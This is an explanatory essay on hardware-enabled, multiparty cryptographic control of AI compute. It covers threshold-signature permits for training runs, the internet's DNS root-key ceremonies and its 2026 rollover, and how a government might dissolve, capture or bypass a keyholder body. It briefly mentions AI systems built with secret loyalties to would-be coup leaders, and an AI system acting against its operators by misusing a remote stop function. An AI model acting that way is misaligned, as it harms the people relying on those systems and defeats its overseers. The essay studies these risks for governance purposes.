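A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can use it to check the signature but not to produce one.

A chip in such a system would store a list of accepted public keys, in hardware or in firmware (the software built into a device). Before a large training run, the developer would send the keyholders a description of the job. If they approved, they would sign a permit stating what could run, on which machines and until when. The chip would start the job only if the signature matched a key on its list and the permit had not expired.

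A permit's expiry date determines what happens when the keyholders do nothing. If permits never expired, the keyholders could prevent new work but not stop work they had already approved. If permits lasted a week, the keyholders could stop a run by declining to renew its permit, but a missed meeting could also stop it.

Keys also need replacing, because holders lose them, thieves may copy them and members leave. Usually the holder uses the current key to sign a message adding its successor to the list of accepted keys, and a later message removes the old key. A firmware update can also change the list. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), consumer devices typically accept new firmware if the manufacturer has signed it with its private key. If AI chips worked the same way, the manufacturer could replace the keyholders without asking them. Control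 over the list therefore matters at least as much as the number of people who must sign.

### Five of nine

In a threshold scheme, a signature requires any k of the n key holders. With nine holders and a threshold of five, any of the 126 possible groups of five could approve a training run.

The best-known way to divide a key, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses a curve whose equation has degree four. The key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each of the nine holders receives a different point on the curve. Any five points determine the curve and therefore the key. Four points are consistent with every possible key, so four holders together learn nothing about it.

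Combining the shares puts the complete key in one place briefly. Newer methods avoid this by having each of the five compute part of the signature. A device could also store nine separate public keys and count the valid signatures. With separate keys, someone has to change the list in every device when a member leaves. With one divided key, enough of the current holders can issue new shares to a new group without changing the devices, but the old shares still work together unless their holders destroy them.

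The threshold also determines how many holders it takes to block a decision. In a five-of-nine scheme, any five holders can block a signature by refusing, whereas any one can if all nine must sign. If each holder is unavailable one time in ten, independently of the others, all nine will be available only 39 percent of the time, but at least five will be available 99.9 percent of the time.

That calculation depends on the holders being independent. If five of them take instructions from the same minister, that minister can sign or refuse at will, even though the cryptography works.

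### Four arguments for dividing control

The early statement that later writers usually cite is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. It discusses several ways to regulate AI through its hardware. One is a licence on the chip that a regulator would renew periodically and the chip's producer would administer. If the licence expired, the chip would stop or slow down.

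The paper also describes "multiparty control", which would divide the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties or give it to a third party. The parties could be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, using digital votes and vetoes. In the version it describes, a chip would begin processing only after all of them had signed. The paper cites as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires more than one authorised person. It calls multiparty control speculative and says that only extreme scenarios may justify it.

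Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested a blunter control in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Industrial-scale AI hardware would need signatures from three major international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would serve every device, so the bodies could not favour one country by switching off only another's data centres. They also could not stop one dangerous training run without stopping everyone else's, so they might hesitate to use the power even in an emergency.

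In a third design, the holders would share control of the rules and would not have to approve each job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a three-part series of reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. A "guarantee processor" would enforce rules on how an AI chip is used, and authorised parties could update those rules after the chip was sold. If those parties could not agree on an update, the chip would keep working under the old rules, whereas a disagreement under Buterin's plan would stop the machines.

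The reports discuss sharing control of these updates among several parties. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an update could change how the device accepts future updates, so a single signed update could in principle replace all the signatories. It adds that the parties can easily prove to each other that they signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that they have not secretly signed another would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key.

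In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue for dividing control because advanced AI could help a few people seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a small group could keep the most dangerous capabilities to itself. To reduce the last risk, Davidson et al. recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders.

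This advice is about access to AI systems, but a similar argument applies to compute keys. A head of government who needed five independent signatures for a large training run could not easily use it to prepare a coup in secret. The argument also counts against a badly designed keyholder body, because anyone who controlled the body could refuse compute to everyone else.

### The root key of the domain name system

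The internet already has a key that no one can use alone. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010 its top level, the root, has carried digital signatures that let resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, detect forged answers. The root key signs a small set of other keys, which sign the data.

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the root key under a contract with ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names. The American company Verisign maintains the root data and holds the everyday signing keys. The root key stays inside tamper-resistant hardware at two guarded US sites, in Virginia and California.

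Volunteers from outside these organisations take part in using the key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 33 of them, including the backups. (IANA is the name for the set of internet registry functions that PTI performs.)

| Group | Volunteers | How many must take part | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic officers, eastern site | 7 | 3 | Activate the hardware that holds the key |
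| Cryptographic officers, western site | 7 | 3 | The same |
| Recovery key share holders | 7 | 5 | Help restore the key from an encrypted backup |
| Backup representatives | 12 | — | Stand by for vacancies |

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the thresholds. Each officer's credential is kept in a safe deposit box at the site, and no officer takes home any part of the root key. At least three officers must insert their credentials, one after another, before the hardware will sign, and they must stay at the site while it is active. Officers usually attend one or two of these "key ceremonies" a year and attest that the staff followed the procedure, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. The operator calls more than three officers each time in case a flight is late (IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*).

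The recovery share holders travel only in an emergency. Their shares protect the backup, and no person or organisation may ever hold the complete secret that the shares form. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

Expiry dates limit how much PTI can sign in advance. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days and may not expire more than 180 days ahead. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA added an exception that lets PTI prepare signatures further ahead if future ceremonies are in doubt. To use it, PTI and Verisign must agree, and their executives must approve.

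Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), PTI can continue signing in an emergency if the volunteers are unavailable. This is sensible for a system the whole internet uses, but it means their refusal would cause delay and embarrassment without necessarily stopping the operator.

ICANN appoints the volunteers from people who submit statements of interest, and it announced eight new ones on 18 November 2025, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025). Nobody directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign is eligible. The 21 active officers and share holders come from 17 countries, and four have served since 2010. The operator's position is less permanent because it depends on a contract, and IANA's *Policies and Procedures* includes a plan for transferring the operator's role to a successor.

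### Replacing the root key in October 2026

Changing the root key is harder than replacing a volunteer, because resolvers all over the world have to accept the new key. Each resolver stores the root keys it trusts, a working example of an accepted-key list. The first replacement, planned for 2017, was postponed to 2018 because some resolvers were not ready. IANA generated another key in 2023 but abandoned it for one generated in April 2024. In July 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, described the introduction of the April 2024 key as smooth and predictable.

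IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes the new key alongside the old one |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically should begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over signing |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA is due to revoke the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA is due to remove the old key from the root |

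During the first month, the old key was used to sign the new one. A resolver that updates automatically adds a new key only after the key has appeared in the root, signed with the current key, for a set period. Other resolvers get the new key through a software update or from their administrators.

The change took place on schedule. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the replacement was complete and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. In future, IANA wants to replace the key about every three years and publish each new one roughly two years before it is needed, so that a spare is ready if something goes wrong.

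The root key shows that volunteers from many countries can share a credential and keep to a schedule for 16 years. It is weaker evidence that a keyholder body would work, because the officers confirm a routine procedure whose correct result everyone knows beforehand. Members of a keyholder body would have to judge whether a training run was safe while companies and governments pressed them for an answer. Resolver operators also control their own lists of trusted keys, whereas a compute key would restrict a data centre only if its owner could not change the list alone.

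### Doubts about feasibility

A signature requirement affects only hardware that checks for signatures, so a scheme that began with new chips would not cover older ones. Enforcing new rules would also require mandatory updates, because an operator could decline to install voluntary ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says voluntary updates are enough if the aim is only to show outsiders which rules a chip follows.

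Controlling compute may also become less useful. Sastry and colleagues note that developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and that better methods may let them spread training over several smaller data centres. Some specialised systems never needed much compute. But the most capable systems each year will probably still need the most, as long as adding more continues to improve them. Compute keys could therefore delay dangerous abilities or determine who reaches them first, but they probably could not keep them scarce forever.

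Criminals, a hostile state or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes might misuse a remote stop function to shut down computers that hospitals or power companies rely on. The paper therefore says that remote enforcement may be worthwhile only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and that it should cover only a narrow set of uses.

Keyholders would also need to know what they were approving. A developer may not want to tell nine outsiders how it trains its best model, since any of them could leak it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These cryptographic methods prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a training run stays below a size limit without disclosing the model's design. It is much harder to see how such a proof could show that the model will be safe, since experts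 do not agree on what safety requires.

Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one actor to do something reckless, but if everyone must sign, each signatory can block useful work or demand something in return for approving it. A threshold such as five of nine removes that individual veto, but it also lets five members overrule the other four. A government or company that wanted control of the key would then need to win over or appoint only five people.

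## Whether a keyholder body could be dissolved and refounded

A legislature could dissolve a keyholder body as easily as South Korea's Assembly dissolved its broadcasting regulator. Whether the government could then sign permits is less certain, because that depends on where the keys are and who can change the list of accepted keys. No such body exists yet, so these conclusions are inferred from other refoundings, and the country in the following example is invented.

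### Forty days instead of five years

The country has a Compute Permit Board with nine keyholders, five of whom must sign before a large training run can start. Each serves for nine years, and one term ends each year on 31 December. A new government takes office on 5 January 2031 and wants five keyholders who will sign whatever it asks, but none of the current nine will do so.

The government fills its first seat through ordinary appointments on 1 January 2032 and its fifth on 1 January 2036. If the country votes every four years, the government will have filled only four seats by the next election and must win again to fill the fifth. The government would need less time if some current members already agreed with it.

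The number of signatures required affects how long it takes to control the Board and how long it takes to block it:

| Signatures needed out of nine | Years of appointments before the government can sign | Years before it can block every permit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

A refounding law replaces all nine members at once, which makes their staggered terms useless. Slovakia's government approved its whistleblower bill 40 days before the old office was due to close. At that pace, the Board would close on 14 February 2031. South Korea's law took effect four days after the final vote. If the government followed the Slovak timetable up to the final vote and the Korean one afterwards, the Board would close on 29 January.

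The government would still have to appoint at least five new keyholders. South Korea's new commission took about six months to hold its first meeting with a quorum. A drafter could avoid a similar delay by providing for temporary keyholders, much as the Slovak law provided for a temporary head.

### What happens to the keys

Repealing the Board's founding law would not change the accepted-key list in any chip. Five former keyholders who had kept their shares could still sign a permit that every chip would accept, so the government has to deal with the keys as well as the keyholders.

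The simplest solution is for the successor body to inherit the keys along with the building and the files. A general clause on property would cover the hardware and any credentials stored on the premises. If the members' credentials are in safe deposit boxes at the site, as they are for the internet's root key, their replacements could sign on their first day, so dissolving the body would be enough to gain control of the keys. If a state-owned company held the keys, a liquidator could get them without any new law, just as liquidators took over the management of Poland's broadcasters.

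The new body will find it harder to inherit the key if each member keeps a share somewhere else. The government then needs five of the nine to hand over their shares. A court can order them to do so and fine those who refuse, but members who have destroyed their shares cannot comply. In that case dissolving the body causes delay, and if five members destroy their shares and there is no backup, the old key is lost for good.

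The government could instead order the chips' manufacturer to replace the keys on the accepted-key list through a firmware update, which would also make the former members' shares worthless. The government would gain control as fast as the update spread, provided that the country's courts had jurisdiction over the manufacturer. A country that imports its chips has less power over a foreign company, although it could threaten to bar the company from its market. If updates are voluntary, data centres could also delay the change by declining them. For most countries, this route would probably give the government control late or not at all.

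The keys could also lapse because nobody transfers them or changes the list. New work would then stop at once, and current work would stop when its permits expire. The government can stop others from computing this way, but it cannot choose who may continue, and its own projects stop too. This would suit a government that wanted to halt AI development. Any other government would soon call the stoppage an emergency and use it to justify an order to the manufacturer.

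The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, needs four of its six commissioners to act, and only two seats are filled. According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026), it has not resolved a single enforcement case since May 2025, and its backlog rose from 154 cases to 307 in a year. The people it regulates have more freedom as a result, because nobody can fine them. A keyholder body without enough members would instead restrict developers, who could not start work without a permit. But if chips were designed to run freely when no permit is available, a government could remove the controls on compute by leaving the seats empty.

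Finally, permits may still need signatures from other countries' keyholders. Suppose three countries each appoint three of the nine members, a permit needs five signatures, and one country uses dissolution to replace its own three members. Those three are two short of the number needed to either sign or block a permit, so the country gains nothing. If a permit needed seven signatures, the same three could block every permit, so the country could cause delay but would not gain control. Both results assume that the country cannot change the list of accepted keys by itself.

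### The person who controls the list

Whoever controls the list of accepted keys can override the Board. If the manufacturer replaced the Board's keys with the defence ministry's on the government's orders, all nine members would keep their titles, salaries and protected terms, but their signatures would have no effect. If the government instead captured the Board and all its keys while an independent body controlled the list, that body could remove the captured keys in its next update.

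The decisive office may therefore be one that the founding law barely mentions, such as the head of the manufacturer's firmware team. If a minister can give that person orders, the keyholders' nine-year terms give little protection. The government would then have no reason to refound the Board, since it could bypass the members without the publicity of removing them.

In Poland, a registry court refused to register the liquidation of Polish Radio, but the minister's appointees ran the company anyway because people inside it accepted their authority. A chip would have rejected their signatures unless their keys were on its list. Cryptography can therefore enforce a rule that a government would otherwise ignore, but it would work equally well for a government that had changed the list unlawfully.

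Designers can give keyholders control of the list by making chips accept only changes signed by five current members. Firmware updates must then meet the same requirement, since an update signed only by the manufacturer could otherwise remove it.

### When a US president can dismiss the keyholders

In the United States, a president might be able to remove the members of a keyholder body without any new law. In March 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, whose dismissal the Supreme Court considered in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). He cited none of the grounds for removal the statute allowed and told the two members that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

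The majority reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it on his behalf. It found that the commission exercised executive power when it made binding rules, investigated companies and decided cases against them, and sued in federal court. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court also described executive power more generally, as carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A federal body that granted or refused permits to AI developers would very probably fit that description. The president could then remove any of its nine members at will, whatever term the law set.

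The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs until 2038, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before she took office. She denies it. By five votes to four, the justices let her stay while her lawsuit continues. They held that the president had to explain the evidence to her and give her a way to respond and a deadline before he could remove her for cause.

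They justified the exception by pointing to two earlier national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control. Private shareholders chose 20 of the second bank's 25 directors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may need similar precedents from the country's early years to keep their protection. Licensing computation has no obvious precedent from that period.

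The *Slaughter* ruling left open whether Congress can protect members of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and officials who do not exercise executive power from removal. Congress might therefore try giving the keys to a specialised court or a private corporation. The keyholders could not be sure of their tenure until the Supreme Court ruled on the arrangement, and that ruling might take years.

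Protection like Cook's also has limits. The Court allowed Trump to try again if he followed a proper procedure, and in October 2026 he set up a three-member committee that includes his top economic adviser. The committee plans a closed hearing on 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook has declined to appear and that her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made.

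### Why dismissal may not deliver control

A president who dismisses keyholders does not automatically gain their power to sign. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The End of Independent Agencies* explains that presidents cannot fill vacancies on multi-member commissions with temporary appointees, although they can in ordinary departments. They must wait for the Senate to confirm new members. Until then, a commission with a quorum rule may have too few members to act, even to do what the president wants.

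This happened to the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, ten days after the two rulings. Trump dismissed two of its members and a third resigned, leaving it with no members, according to Roll Call's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* (2026). The White House cited the Supreme Court's decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump ousts bipartisan commission in latest effort to reshape elections before midterm* reported that the commission could take no official action until the Senate confirmed new members.

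If a majority of the members in office can decide, as at South Korea's old broadcasting regulator, a president can dismiss opponents until only supporters remain. If decisions instead require five signatures however many members remain, a president with three supporters among the nine keyholders could dismiss the other six, but the remaining three could not supply the five signatures.

A fixed quorum may also make a president hesitate to dismiss members who are needed to meet it. Kalpana Kotagal is the last Democrat on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work. Trump has dismissed two of her Democratic colleagues, but without Kotagal the commission would have fewer than the three members it needs for major decisions. Democrats predict that he will dismiss her once the Senate confirms his latest nominee, according to the Los Angeles Times'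 *A lone voice of dissent against Trump's agenda remains* (2026). The White House has not explained why it kept her, so the quorum may not be the reason.

A Senate that quickly confirms the president's nominees removes this obstacle. Congress would then find it hard to take the keys back. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in his *Slaughter* opinion that a president would probably veto a law that reduced his control over agencies, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress would do better to settle the limits before it creates the body.

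One option is to make the body's powers depend on its members' protection from dismissal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* argues that some existing agencies may be open to legal challenge because Congress would not have created them if it had known that the president could dismiss their heads. A law on compute keys could state in advance that the power to issue permits ends if a court strikes down the members' protection from dismissal. The president would not inherit that power, but all the controlled chips would then either stop or run without restrictions.

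### Defences and their weak points

At least six defences could make refounding slower or less useful. Each has some support in what governments and courts have done, and each has a weakness:

| Defence | Case that supports it | Case that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents move to any successor body | Britain's Information Commissioner became chair of the new Commission | South Korea's law moved the staff but excluded the commissioners |
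| Changes wait until current terms end | Spain's 2011 law replaced board members gradually | Spain's parliament dropped this approach in 2013 |
| Courts automatically suspend a closure | A suspension kept Slovakia's whistleblower office open | Poland's government ignored a Constitutional Tribunal order |
| A treaty guarantees the seats | EU law helped protect Attila Péterfalvi in Hungary in 2026 | András Baka won in Strasbourg but received money and no post |
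| Keyholders sit in several jurisdictions | Volunteers from 17 countries help control the internet's root key | The key's operator can continue without them in an emergency |
| Existing holders must approve key changes | The old root key signed the new one | Poland's minister used liquidation, which the Broadcasting Act did not mention |

A clause that moves incumbents to the successor body hardly obstructs an honest reform. But a majority that can abolish the Board by ordinary law can repeal the clause in the same vote, so it needs to be in higher-ranking law. Even a constitution may not be enough, since Hungary's governing parties replaced the country's constitution without letting András Jóri finish his term.

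Because the members' terms are staggered, a reform that waited for all nine current members to leave would take almost nine years, which is far too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Parliament could instead change the Board's tasks immediately but apply the new appointment rules to each seat as it falls vacant. The government would then need five years to fill five seats, as under the old law, so refounding the Board would save it no time.

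Under an automatic suspension, no closure of the Board would take effect until a court had reviewed it. Unlike an ordinary injunction, this would not require anyone to persuade a judge within days. But the court would need a deadline, or opponents could use the review to block any reform. American officials have had mixed results with injunctions. The Supreme Court let Cook stay in office during her lawsuit, but it kept Slaughter out during hers. It also kept out Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, partly to avoid the disruption of repeatedly removing and reinstating officials.

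Chips could enforce a waiting period themselves, as some internet resolvers do before they trust a new root key. If chips waited 60 days before accepting a new compute key, a court as quick as Slovakia's could suspend even a rushed law before the government used the key. But the delay would also prevent the Board from quickly replacing a lost key. The Board would also need a way to remove a stolen key at once, and anyone who gained control of that process could stop the chips.

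With a treaty seat, a country that refounded the body on its own would breach international law, but the remedy might arrive years later, and states can withdraw from treaties. Distributing the keyholders among several countries adds a practical obstacle, because a parliament that repeals its own laws still cannot make another country's official sign. If five of nine keyholders must sign, no country should have more than four seats. If any two countries might act together, none should have more than two, which requires at least five countries.

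Foreign keyholders cannot stop a government from seizing the data centres on its territory. With enough time and skill, the government's engineers might replace the parts that check signatures. That would probably be slower and more expensive than ordering a firmware update, and other countries might notice.

Requiring the existing holders to approve every key change is the most important technical defence because it protects the accepted-key list. It works only if there is no other way to change the list, such as a factory reset, a repair procedure or a separate firmware key. It also means the holders could block their own replacement by refusing to approve a lawfully appointed successor's key. If five of them lost their keys, nobody could authorise a repair.

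For a single country, the best combination is probably the approval requirement, a waiting period built into the chips, and new appointment rules that apply one seat at a time. None of these requires another state's cooperation, and together they remove most of the advantage of suddenly refounding the body.

### The case against a body that nobody can dissolve

All these defences would protect a bad Board as well as a good one. The government that creates the Board might fill all nine seats with its allies, or companies might win over five members later. Strict protection can also leave an institution unable to act, as it did when the chair of Poland's National Media Council kept his seat while in custody. If a keyholder body could not meet without its chair, a similar case might leave every developer in the country waiting for his return.

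The Board could also make serious mistakes without being corrupt. It might approve a dangerous training run, or refuse permits for an entire field of medical research because its members misunderstood the risk. When an ordinary regulator wrongly refuses a licence, a court can cancel the decision or parliament can change the law. But neither a court nor parliament can produce a valid signature if five keyholders refuse to sign and nobody else can change the list of keyholders.

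Another objection is democratic: five unelected people could stop a government from building a public AI system that it had been elected on a promise to build. Chief Justice John Roberts made the general argument in *Slaughter* when he wrote that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". He meant that voters need to know whom to blame and remove when officials use power badly. The Board's defenders can reply that an elected parliament created it. But a later parliament may disagree, and an unbreakable cryptographic lock would let the earlier parliament overrule the later one indefinitely.

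These are good reasons not to make the Board permanent, but weaker reasons to let a government replace all nine keyholders in 40 days, because the new members could be just as captured or mistaken as the old ones. The law needs a way to dissolve the Board without giving its power to whoever dissolves it.

One lawful way to dissolve a body is to give it an expiry date. The charter of the first national bank in the United States ran out in 1811 because Congress did not renew it. President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension for the second bank in 1832, voters re-elected him, and that bank's charter also ran out, so no one had to dismiss its directors. An expiry date set in advance, like that of a temporary court, cannot be a punishment for members' decisions, though members may still try to please whoever decides on renewal.

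Ending an institution lawfully can still be a mistake. Congress created the second national bank only five years after it let the first one expire. After the second closed, the country had no central bank for almost 80 years. The majority in *Cook* blamed Jackson's campaign against the bank for much of the damage from the financial panics that followed.

A legislature could also require two votes to dissolve the Board, with an election between them. In the invented country, the government could win the first vote in 2031 but would have to wait until after the 2035 election for the second. That wait is about as long as it would take to fill five seats normally, and it would give voters a chance to object. Having an independent court remove one member for misconduct would be faster and would leave the other eight in place.

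The dissolution law should also specify what happens to the keys. It could require the keyholders to destroy them in front of witnesses after signing a final update that removes the permit requirement from every chip. The government would then gain no power over anyone else's compute, but it could use its own without a permit, so the waiting period would still matter to people who fear what it might build.
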